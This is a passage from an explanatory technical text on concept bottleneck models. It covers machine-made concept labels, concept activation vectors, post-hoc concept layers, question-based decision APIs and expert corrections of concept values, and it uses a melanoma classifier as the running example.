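Software can take over the labelling completely. The best-known example is the label-free CBM, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023. Despite its name, it trains on machine-made concept labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that this family of models shares. For the skin classifier, they would work like this.

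Developers first ask a language model which visible features help to identify each class, here melanoma and harmless moles. They combine the answers into a concept set and filter out poor suggestions, though some usually survive. A list for birds might include "sings at dawn", which no photograph can show. Developers who already have an expert's list can use that instead, so that people still decide what the explanation is about. Generated concepts are "human concepts" only in the sense that a language model predicted people would find them useful.

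A vision-language model then scores every photograph against every concept. The usual choice is CLIP, which converts pictures and phrases into vectors of the same length, so that a picture and a fitting description point in similar directions. The score is the cosine similarity between the image vector u and the text vector t:

sim(u, t) = (u · t) / (|u| |t|)

If u is (0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the vector for "blue-white veil", (0.8, 0.6), is 0.96, and its similarity to the vector for "regular pigment network", (−0.8, 0.6), is 0. Real vectors have hundreds of entries. Scoring every pair produces a complete table of n × m scores, which requires computing time but no human judgements.

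The developers then train a concept encoder to reproduce these scores. In some models they skip this step and send CLIP's scores directly to the task predictor, but the hospital then has to run CLIP on every new photograph. Other versions use yes-or-no labels instead of similarity scores. These labels come from a model that answers questions about pictures, or from an object detector, which draws a box around each concept it finds.

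Finally, the developers train the predictor on the task labels, with an added penalty on the size of its weights:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + γ Σ |w|

The penalty raises the training loss for every nonzero weight, so training reduces most weights to exactly zero. A prediction might then use six concepts out of 300, few enough for a person to read.

### Why the list has to be short

A more serious problem is that a predictor can achieve high accuracy from random concept values if there are enough of them, as *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains. Sparsity limits this problem too.

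A long machine-made concept set can give good task accuracy even if its labels are nonsense. Suppose an image network summarises each photograph in two numbers, p and q, and the best score for melanoma is 3p + q. Suppose also that the concepts labelled "veil" and "streaks" are just a = p + q and b = p − q, which have nothing to do with those names. The predictor can still recover the best score exactly, because 2a + b = 3p + q. The same algebra works for a summary of 512 numbers and 512 or more random concepts, as long as 512 of the concepts are linearly independent.

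For this reason, researchers now often compare models' accuracy when each prediction may use only about five concepts. On this measure, Shi and colleagues' model averaged 71.1% across four standard image benchmarks, 2.5 percentage points above the strongest earlier model. It converts both the image and the class name into concept values and compares them, rather than using fixed weights for each class, so a user can type in a new class without retraining. On datasets it had trained for, its accuracy averaged 3.9 points below that of ordinary CLIP, which offers no concept explanation. On new datasets, the gap was 9.8 points.

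A drawback of Shi and colleagues' method is that, as with the species lists, the concept labels come partly from the task label rather than the picture. For each training image, they use an object detector to check only for the concepts that the language model proposed for that image's class, and they label every other concept "absent". If the language model lists "red breast" for robins but omits it for another red-breasted bird, the encoder learns from every photograph of the other bird that no red breast is present.

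### Finding patterns first and naming them later

Label-free CBMs start with words and match them to images, but other methods first find patterns inside a trained network and then name them. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) provides software that does this for language models. It runs a collection of texts through part of a model, records the internal activity, and searches the records for recurring patterns. A person or another language model names each pattern after looking at the texts that activate it most. The software then estimates how much each pattern contributes to the model's output.

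A common tool for finding the patterns is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and rebuild the recorded activity. If h is the activity for one input, the autoencoder calculates a list of pattern strengths z and uses them to produce a reconstruction ĥ. A typical version minimises

Σ |h − ĥ|² + β Σ |z|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most pattern strengths at zero. Each input then activates only a few patterns, so a single word or phrase is more likely to fit each pattern.

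The discover-then-name CBM uses the named patterns as the concepts of a bottleneck model. In March 2026, researchers at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano presented another sparse-autoencoder method, which allows at most five concepts per prediction. Discovering patterns before naming them is attractive because the patterns come from what the network has already learned. In the skin classifier, one pattern might respond to the small rulers that doctors place beside large moles. The classifier may well depend on these rulers, even though no dermatologist would have put them in a concept set.

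The weak point of discover-then-name models is how they name patterns. They compare each pattern with a large vocabulary, and Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) warn in *Caption Bottleneck Models* that this can produce brittle or overly general names. If "ruler" is not in the vocabulary, a ruler pattern gets the nearest word that is. Debole and colleagues point out that people also can't specify in advance which concepts they want. A clinic that needs explanations in terms of streaks, veils and networks might get none of them.

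*Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (Jain, 2023) tested automatically discovered concepts as training labels. The method cuts images into pieces, groups the pieces that a trained network represents similarly, and treats each group as a concept. An image gets a concept's label if one of its pieces falls within that group. Jain then trained a concept embedding model on these labels in the usual way. When the task was to add two handwritten digits in a picture, the model reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for a network without concepts and 95.3% for a concept embedding model with the correct concept labels.

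The vectors accounted for much of that success. A plain CBM scored only 73.5% when Jain gave it the same discovered labels, compared with 93.1% for a plain CBM with correct labels. On the bird photographs, some of the groups consisted of background, and the model's accuracy fell below that of a network without concepts. In one example, the concepts behind a correct identification of a Black-footed Albatross included a patch of water, which is a reasonable clue to a seabird but not an attribute of the bird.

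Cagliyan and colleagues replace the concept list with ordinary sentences. A model that can describe pictures writes several captions for each image, and a program removes the names of classes and groups so that the captions don't give away the answer. A text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone. To find the concepts afterwards, the researchers delete a phrase and measure how far the score for the correct class falls:

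importance = max(0, score with the phrase − score without it)

They group similar phrases and present the most important groups as the concepts for that class. These concepts don't need to be named separately because they are already phrases from the captions. The classifier never receives the pixels, so it can't use image information that is missing from the text. The caption writer can still make mistakes, such as describing a bird's black bill as yellow.

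### How accurate machine-made labels are

Debole and colleagues compared machine-made labels with human ones. For fairness, they gave every system the concept set the human labellers had used. Precision is the share of a system's positive labels that agree with the human labels, and recall is the share of human positives that the system finds. Both are averages over the concepts, and 1 is a perfect score.

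| Labeller | Simple 3D shapes: precision / recall | Celebrity faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA (answers questions about images) | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO, the best labeller on the birds, came close to the human labels there, but no system did well on all three datasets. The worst results were on computer drawings of coloured objects in an empty room, which are the easiest pictures for a person. Debole and colleagues suspect that these drawings differ too much from the photographs in the models' training data, and doubt that the models are unfamiliar with colours and shapes. If that is right, hospitals should be cautious too, since close-up images of skin are also unlike most pictures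 on the internet.

The bird results need some care, because Debole and colleagues appear to use the 112-concept version with majority-voted labels. A detector would then be marked wrong for correctly finding no white belly in a photograph taken from behind. The three labellers are also modest by 2026 standards. Debole and colleagues left out larger models because developers seldom use them for labelling, given the computing they require. They acknowledge that larger models might label better. The figures therefore describe the labels in published label-free CBMs more reliably than those developers could get today.

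The researchers then trained models on these labels. On the faces, where the task was to predict the celebrity's recorded gender, the label-free CBM scored 0.99 out of 1 for its final answers, and a CBM trained on human labels scored 0.95. The label-free model did worse on the concepts themselves, scoring 0.41 against the human-labelled model's 0.75. On the birds, the label-free model nearly matched the human-labelled one on species (0.68 against 0.69) but scored far lower on concepts (0.25 against 0.91).

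Those concept scores are areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well a model ranks examples that have a concept above those that lack it. On the usual scale, 0.5 means guessing, so 0.25 is hard to take literally. The large gap between the two models is more informative than either score. A developer who looked only at the final answers would miss this gap and conclude that the machine-made labels had done no harm.

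Debole and colleagues' label-free models identified birds less accurately than the original papers had reported. Those papers used generated sets of up to ten thousand concepts, while Debole and colleagues allowed only the 112 human concepts. They suggest that the larger sets preserved more information about the species, whether or not the concepts meant anything. This is consistent with the algebra of random concepts, which shows that meaningless concepts can preserve information.

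Skirzyński and colleagues made a more controlled comparison with pictures of fictional robots. They generated the robots and the rule for classifying them, so they knew every true concept value. A CBM trained on correct labels for 12 concepts that an annotator might list after looking at a sample was 77.6% accurate. When CLIP labelled the same concepts, accuracy fell to 71.9%. The researchers used a label-free CBM in the CLIP condition and a standard one otherwise, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. A concept embedding model's accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 84.8%, and an ordinary network scored 88%. The machine-made labels did more damage when the researchers corrected concept values during prediction, because the corrections often made the plain CBM's answers worse.

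### Adding a few human labels back

A year after their comparison, several of the same researchers tried to combine the two sources in *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned that a vision-language model can be bad at detecting a veil in a picture but still good at giving similar pictures vectors that are close together. They therefore discard the model's concept scores and keep its image vectors. Experts label every concept in a small sample of images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads those labels to the other images based on the distance between their vectors.

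The method measures the similarity of two images with vectors u and v as

K(u, v) = α² exp(−|u − v|² / 2ρ²)

where training sets α and ρ. With both equal to 1, an image at distance 0.5 from a labelled one has a similarity of 0.88, and an image at distance 3 has a similarity of 0.01. If a dermatologist has found a veil in the nearby lesion, her label will strongly affect the estimate for the first image and hardly affect the second. The Gaussian process also reports how uncertain each estimate is, and the uncertainty grows as images get further from any labelled example. Developers then train a linear task predictor on the estimated concept values for the whole training set.

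Debole and colleagues report that, across four datasets, their method predicted concepts more accurately than models that relied on machine-made labels alone, even when experts had labelled only 1% of the images. Accuracy kept rising as they added more human labels. The concept probabilities were also better calibrated: when the model predicted a 70% chance of a veil, a veil was present closer to 70% of the time. The method needs access to the vision-language model's internal vectors, and the basic version has to run that model on every new image.

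For the skin classifier, 1% of the training set is 50 photographs, which need 150 labels instead of 15,000. A dermatologist could finish them in a morning. But 50 photographs contain very few examples of anything rare. If veils appear in 2% of lesions, a random sample would include about one, and every estimate of a veil would depend on that one example. Debole and colleagues use the model's uncertainty to choose what to ask the experts next, but in their experiments they use it to choose which concepts to label, not which images, so it would not help find more veils in the other 4,950 photographs.

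## Supplying concepts to a model that is already trained

All of these labels go into building a new model. A hospital that has already bought a classifier can test it with a probe set of only a few dozen photographs, as long as the supplier lets the hospital read the classifier's internal activity.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). An analyst collects a probe set of photographs that show a veil and a second set of random photographs. She runs both through the classifier and records the activity of one layer. Each photograph produces one number per unit in that layer, and these numbers are its coordinates in a space with one dimension per unit.

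The analyst then fits a linear classifier, which places a flat boundary between the veil photographs and the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, has length 1 and points at right angles to this boundary, towards the veil side.

Suppose the layer has only two units. The veil photographs lie around the point (5, 4) and the random ones around (1, 1), with the same spread in every direction. The boundary then crosses the line between these points at a right angle at its midpoint, (3, 2.5). The step from (1, 1) to (5, 4) is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6).

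The analyst now checks whether moving along v changes the diagnosis. Let a be a photograph's activations and h(a) the melanoma score that the rest of the network calculates from them. The photograph's sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each unit's activity. If h(a) = a₁² − 3a₂, the gradient is (2a₁, −3) and S = 1.6a₁ − 1.8. A lesion at (2, 1) has a melanoma score of 1 and a sensitivity of 1.4. Moving it 0.1 along v, to (2.08, 1.06), raises its score to about 1.15, as the derivative predicts.

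The TCAV score is the share of a class's photographs with positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (melanoma photographs with S > 0) / (all melanoma photographs)

When the first unit's activations for four melanomas are 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3, the sensitivities are −1.0, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.0. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75.

A set of unrelated photographs would also produce a vector and a score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, the test correctly discarded "dotted" despite its high score for zebras, and kept "striped".

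The method needs few examples. Using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, the researchers found that "arms" mattered more to a network's "dumbbell" class than the other concepts they tried. They also found that "female" was highly relevant to the "apron" class, although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

### Sensitivity along a direction

A high TCAV score means that small steps along v usually raise the output. It doesn't measure how much they raise it, because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. If every melanoma had a sensitivity of 0.001 to "veil", that concept would score 1, while a concept with a sensitivity of 10 for half the melanomas and −0.001 for the rest would score 0.5. Kim and colleagues note that an analyst could use a measure that includes the size of the effect. If the melanoma score is a weighted sum of the layer's units, the gradient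 is the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

The direction may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three most similar were pinstripes, probably because executives wear suits. Similarly, if most of the veil photographs came from a clinic that places a ruler beside each lesion, the "veil" direction would partly represent the ruler. The significance test wouldn't detect this, because the ruler would affect the score similarly in all 500 runs.

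Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Then they removed the captions. A network that still classified the pictures well must have been using the image. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched the results of this check. Fifty online workers who looked at heat maps for the same task correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time. The test favoured TCAV, though, because the researchers could vary image and caption separately, whereas a veil rarely appears without other changes in a lesion's colour.

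They also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. At grade 1, one type of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score even though doctors associate it with a higher grade. This was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV only measures sensitivity and offers no way to do so.

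The starting point, a linear classifier on a finished network's activations (a linear probe), can recover concepts less accurately than a model trained to predict them. Koh and colleagues used linear probes to recover the knee concepts from an ordinary X-ray network. The probes' average correlation with the radiologists' labels was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the team's bottleneck models.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found three further complications in concept vectors. Vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, mix in other concepts, and depend on where in the picture the concept appears. On a melanoma task, the choice of photographs *without* the concept substantially changed what a vector meant. An analyst who wants a vector for "veil" but compares veiled lesions with unrelated photographs may get one for "skin lesion" instead,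 so it's better to compare them with lesions that have no veil.

### Two probe sets, two explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much the probe set matters. They used three methods to explain one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and ran each method twice, once with 19,733 labelled pictures from the ADE20k collection and once with 10,103 from the Pascal collection.

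The first method predicts the network's answer from a weighted sum of the concepts people labelled in each picture. With the ADE20k dataset, the main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the Pascal dataset, they were plaything and road, and "dog" was important for a corn field.

The second method, NetDissect, labels individual units with the concept that activates them most. Of the 123 units that received a label from both collections, 60 had very different labels. Unit 239 was labeled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a unit's score for the other collection's concept was usually too low to count as a detection, so the differences usually can't be explained by a unit responding to two unrelated things.

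In a test of TCAV, researchers built two vectors for each of 32 concepts and compared their directions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.08, so the two vectors for a concept were typically almost at right angles. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with average areas under the ROC curve of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. This is possible because, in a space with many dimensions, very different boundaries can separate nearly the same images. The difference in direction is harmless for detecting a concept, but TCAV uses the direction itself, so the two vectors can give different sensitivities.

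Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the different mix of pictures in each dataset. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. The researchers recommend a probe set that resembles the model's training data. A hospital may find this advice hard to follow if the model's supplier won't describe that data.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

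Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network can detect a bed and uses it to recognise the room. If beds are harder to detect than bedrooms, the explanation is doubtful. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore trained linear models to detect the concepts from a standard image network's features, and compared their performance with that of the scene classifier on its own classes.

Their measure was normalised average precision. When pictures are ranked by how strongly a model predicts a concept, the score is higher if the pictures that contain the concept are near the top. The score is calculated as if every concept and class were equally rare, so common ones have no advantage. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird dataset, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

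They also looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten random scenes, using a method that splits a prediction into concept vectors and a remainder. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for toilet to 9.6% for screen door.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scenes, while each concept had only a linear model on top of existing features. The researchers also tried features from a scene network and saw no significant difference. The bird figure isn't comparable with Koh and colleagues' concept error of 3% to 4%, which is a different measure and comes from encoders trained on the concepts. The results still undermine the assumption that a concept in an explanation must be a simpler step towards the answer.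 "Screen door", for example, may appear because screen doors and bathrooms occur together in the probe set.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues then recruited 125 online workers to see whether people could apply such explanations. Each worker saw ten pictures and ticked the concepts present in each. The software added up the explanation's weights for the ticked concepts to score each of four scenes. The researchers chose pictures for which ticking the concepts correctly would always give the network's answer. A comparison group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each scene.

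| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in a picture that the worker ticked. Workers guessing at random would predict the network's answer 25% of the time, so all four explanations helped. But workers did barely better with concepts than with examples and took longer, and results varied widely between workers. A worker who ticked the concepts perfectly would have scored 100%, so the entire shortfall came from mistakes in recognising them.

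The workers also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts after seeing how often each matched the network. About 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on these preferences. Recognition was already worse at 16 concepts than at 8, and they didn't test it beyond 32. They add that developers debugging a model might accept longer explanations than these workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

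### Labelled examples or discovered features in language models

Analysts can build concept vectors for text in the same way. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such vectors with sparse autoencoders, which find patterns without concept labels, in two of Google's Gemma 2 language models. It tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text and how well it could steer the model, which means changing the model's activity so that it writes about the concept.

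One of the simplest methods was among the best at detecting concepts. It subtracts the average activations of examples without the concept from the average of those with it. In the two-unit example, this gives (4, 3), the same direction as the linear classifier, although the two usually differ when the activations are spread unevenly. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either test.

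This favours labelled examples when somebody already knows which concept to look for. It says less about searching for concepts nobody has thought of.

### Giving a finished model a concept layer

Concept vectors can also form the concept encoder of a new CBM. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how to do this without retraining the original network. Developers keep the network up to one of its last layers and build a vector cᵢ for each concept from 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. The value of concept i for an image with activations a is its projection onto that vector:

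concept value = (a · cᵢ) / |cᵢ|²

They then train a weighted sum of these values to predict the task labels, with a penalty that keeps most weights small or at zero. This step needs task labels for many images but no more concept labels. The images used to build the vectors can come from a different dataset. For a skin-lesion network trained on HAM10000, the researchers took eight concepts, including blue-white veil, from Derm7pt, with 100 images per concept, or 800 concept labels in total. On the birds, they report that a standard CBM needed 20 times as many labels to perform similarly.

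When the eight or so concepts leave out useful information, developers can add a second predictor that works directly on the activations. They train it while holding the concept weights fixed, so that it corrects the remaining errors. This is the hybrid version in the table. The skin results are areas under the ROC curve, and the others are accuracies.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Hybrid |
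|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions from another collection (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| Birds | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| 100 everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |

The concept-only version matched the original on the first skin collection but scored 0.085 lower on the second, a drop that a hospital would probably notice. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that it matches the original on both. The second collection is also the better guide to how the model would do on a new hospital's photographs, because the original network hadn't trained on it.

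The hybrid's second predictor is a side channel. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, it mostly corrects wrong predictions and does not change confident ones, though they accept that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the direct connection as preserving accuracy but reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck.

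Developers can avoid labelled images by using CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "stripes" as the concept vector. On CIFAR-100, this raised the concept-only accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0%. But the text version used 527 concepts instead of 170, and a longer list can improve accuracy whatever its concepts mean. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as blue-white veils. A newer variant, *Concepts from Representations* (2026), extracts its concepts from the network's activations and has a multimodal language model name them.

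Users can see the weights, so they can edit the model. In one of the datasets, wine glasses often appear on dining tables, so a model may use the table as evidence for the glass. Setting the weight between them to 0 stops this in every future picture. In a user study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that such edits could significantly improve performance in new conditions, without retraining or data from those conditions.

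The weighted sum in a post-hoc CBM explains that model's output, not the output of the network it was built from. If the hospital's classifier labels a lesion as melanoma and the post-hoc CBM does not, the weighted sum doesn't explain the classifier's label. The hospital has to either replace the classifier with the post-hoc CBM and accept any loss of accuracy, or treat the weighted sum as an approximate explanation of the classifier's output.

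### Making the original network respond to corrections

Concept values are harder to correct in a post-hoc model than in a standard CBM because the post-hoc model's values aren't probabilities. In the two-unit example, a typical photograph with a veil has a value of 6.4 and a typical random photograph has 1.4. A dermatologist can't record "no veil" by entering 0, so someone has to decide which value means "absent". An ordinary network has no concept values to overwrite. Koh and colleagues pointed out that even when a combination of units predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes.

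In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) train a probe to predict concepts from the activations of one layer in a trained network, using a small validation set with concept labels. When a person corrects a concept, their software searches for new activations that make the probe's prediction match the correction while staying as close as possible to the old activations. The rest of the network then calculates its output from the new activations.

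In the two-unit example, suppose the probe gives the probability of a veil as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ − 3.9)))

The probe gives a lesion at (5, 4) a 92% chance of having a veil, and with the same h as before, its melanoma score is 13. The dermatologist sees no veil. The nearest point where the probe gives 8% is (1, 1), where the melanoma score is −2. The network's weights haven't changed, and it can still diagnose lesions without corrections.

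Such an edit works only if the network uses the same information as the probe. If the network relies on other units that also respond to veils, moving the activations may change the probe's output without changing the diagnosis. Laguna and colleagues therefore also fine-tune the network so that its outputs improve after corrections. They report that chest X-ray networks fine-tuned this way responded to corrections better than CBMs did. However, fine-tuning alters the model that the hospital bought.

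### Concepts written as questions

Developers can also supply a concept to a trained language model by writing a question. In 2026, companies began to sell models built for this purpose, and Skirzyński and colleagues call them typed decision models. The developer fixes the questions and the permitted answers, the model returns an answer to each question with a probability, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that such a system is a CBM, with the questions as its concepts and the rule as its task predictor.

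TypeSafe AI announced the first well-known example, Jev, on 15 September 2026. Jev can choose among options, score an input against a rubric or estimate whether a statement is true, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). OpenAI's Decisions API, which runs on its GPT-6 Luna model, has three similar types of question. According to TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a "predicate" returns the probability that a condition holds, a "choice" picks one option from a list, and a "score" places the input on an ordered scale. The score is an average weighted by probability, so if the model gives severity levels 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 2.5.

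The skin classifier would need three predicates, one of which might be "The lesion has a hazy bluish film over part of it". If the model returned 0.9 for streaks, 0.7 for a veil and 0.1 for a regular network, the weights used earlier would give a melanoma score of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. This method requires no concept labels, and if a dermatologist writes the rule herself, it requires no task labels either. Adding "ragged border" means writing one more sentence and giving it a weight.

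Running costs are also low. TuttoTech gives the price as $0.10 per million input tokens (the units of text or images that the model reads), with no charge for output. A single request can contain up to 400 questions, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). That is more than twelve times the number of concepts Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing to a person.

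Using a model's answers reduces the number of labels needed, but the answers can be wrong, so developers still need some labelled examples to check them. When Skirzyński and colleagues asked a language model about the parts of their fictional robots, it answered about 80% of the questions correctly, but it did no better than chance on knees, which are hard to see in the small pictures. Developers can inspect the rule, but how the model arrived at 0.7 for "veil" is as hidden as the workings of any other large network.

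Developers can use the probabilities to decide when to involve a person. In TuttoTech's example, a customer complains of being charged twice, and the model assigns the message to the billing department with a probability of 0.95. The program forwards the message automatically if the probability is above a threshold the developer sets. Otherwise, an employee decides where it goes. A clinic could apply the same rule to each concept, so that a veil probability of 0.97 goes straight into the weighted sum and one of 0.55 goes to a dermatologist first.

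## Correcting concepts while the model is predicting

A dermatologist who takes over an uncertain case from a CBM can correct the model's concept values instead of only accepting or rejecting its diagnosis.

Suppose the skin classifier's encoder returns 0.2 for streaks, 0.9 for a veil and 0.1 for a regular network. The score is

−2 + 2.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

which gives a melanoma probability of 54%. The screen shows the three values beside the photograph. The dermatologist agrees about the veil and the network but sees clear streaks at the lower margin, so she sets that value to 1. The predictor runs again. The score rises by 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, to 2.15, and the probability rises to 90%. The encoder doesn't need to run a second time.

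If S is the set of concepts that the person has checked, the predictor computes

y = f(c̃), where c̃ᵢ = cᵢ for concepts in S and c̃ᵢ = ĉᵢ for the others

Here cᵢ is the person's value and ĉᵢ is the encoder's. The weights stay the same, so if the next lesion has the same kind of streaks, the encoder will probably miss them again. The other concept values don't change either. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from an intervention in a causal model, where changing one variable also changes whatever depends on it.

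People can make the same kind of edit to ask what-if questions. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' earlier paper on concept embeddings, a user changes the size of a black bird with a black beak from medium to large, and the model's answer might change from crow to raven.

### What replaces the predicted value

Entering 1 for "present" works in the skin classifier because its predictor takes values between 0 and 1. In many other CBMs, the predictor takes logits, the unbounded numbers that the logistic function turns into probabilities. A probability p has the logit

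z = ln(p / (1 − p))

so 0.2 becomes −1.39 and 0.9 becomes 2.20. In these models, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains, a correction has to change z. A dermatologist who typed 1 for "present" would be telling the predictor that streaks were 73% likely, and typing 0 for "absent" would mean 50%. Complete certainty would require an infinite logit, so developers have to pick a large finite number. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

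In a concept embedding model, the predictor receives a mixture of a "present" vector v⁺ and an "absent" vector v⁻ for each concept. A correction sets the mixing probability to 1 or 0. With the vectors used earlier, (3, 1) and (−1, 2), a predicted probability of 0.1 gives the mixture (−0.6, 1.9). If a person says that the concept is present, the predictor receives (3, 1) instead. One formula covers both designs:

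vᵢ = qᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − qᵢ) vᵢ⁻, where qᵢ = μᵢ cᵢ + (1 − μᵢ) pᵢ

μᵢ is 1 if someone has checked the concept and 0 if not. For a CBM with values between 0 and 1, v⁺ is simply 1 and v⁻ is 0.

The person supplies only a yes or a no, but the replacement vector can also contain other details of the image. Those details may account for part of any improvement after a correction.

### Training a model to use corrections

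Developers usually train CBMs without corrections but expect corrections to work well on the finished models. If the predictor has learned only from the encoder's outputs, a correction can change the score by the wrong amount. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.6 when streaks are present and 0.4 when they are absent. To add 2.5 to the score for streaks, the predictor needs a weight of 12.5, because the two values are only 0.2 apart. If a dermatologist then corrects a 0.4 to 1, the score rises by 7.5, three times as much as it should.

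Independent training avoids this problem because the predictor learns from human labels of 0 and 1. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) found that corrections were generally most effective in independently trained models, and it gives the same explanation. However, Koh and colleagues' bird model was less accurate with independent training than with joint training.

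Another solution is to include corrections in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this for their embedding model with a procedure called RandInt. During training, RandInt replaces each predicted concept probability with the true label 25% of the time, at random. When it does this for a lesion with a veil, the predictor receives only the "present" vector, so the error in the diagnosis adjusts only that vector. This made the model respond significantly better to corrections. It didn't help the other models they tested, whose concepts have no separate vectors to train.

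RandInt penalises a wrong answer equally whether the model has received one correction or twenty, so training gives it no particular reason to improve as help accumulates. *Learning to Receive Help* addresses this with an intervention-aware model. Each training step starts with a random set of corrected concepts, and the software then makes T further corrections, one after another. The task loss combines the error before and after these further corrections:

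L_task = (L_before + γᵀ L_after) / (1 + γᵀ)

The researchers used γ = 1.1. With six further corrections, γᵀ is 1.77, so the error after the corrections gets 64% of the weight.

A small network chooses those further corrections. It is trained to imitate a rule that picks the concept whose true value would most increase the probability of the correct class. The rule itself only works when the answers are known. After training, a person can use the network to decide which concept to check next.

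Without corrections, the intervention-aware model was about as accurate as an ordinary embedding model on birds (78.0% against 79.0%) and more accurate on the celebrity faces (38.1% against 31.0%). Correcting a random quarter of the concepts improved its accuracy by about 10% and made it the most accurate model in the comparison. It improved less when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues retrained it with randomly chosen corrections, so the choice of corrections used in training matters too.

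The method takes longer to train, and a heavy emphasis on learning which concept to check reduced the average area under the ROC curve for the bird concepts from 93.4% to 89.6%. The model also showed more leakage than plain CBMs or ordinary embedding models. In addition, a model that responds strongly to a correct value also responds strongly to a wrong one. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models whose internal features more closely matched the named concepts gained more from correct interventions and lost more from incorrect ones.

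### Which concept to check first

A dermatologist can check every concept for a lesion when there are only three. People won't check all 112 concepts for every bird, so the software needs a rule for choosing which to show first.

The simplest rule is to choose a concept at random, which researchers use as a baseline. A second rule is to start with the concept whose value is closest to 0.5, because the encoder is least certain about it. In the example, the dermatologist would check streaks first, because its value of 0.2 is closer to 0.5 than the other two values, 0.9 and 0.1.

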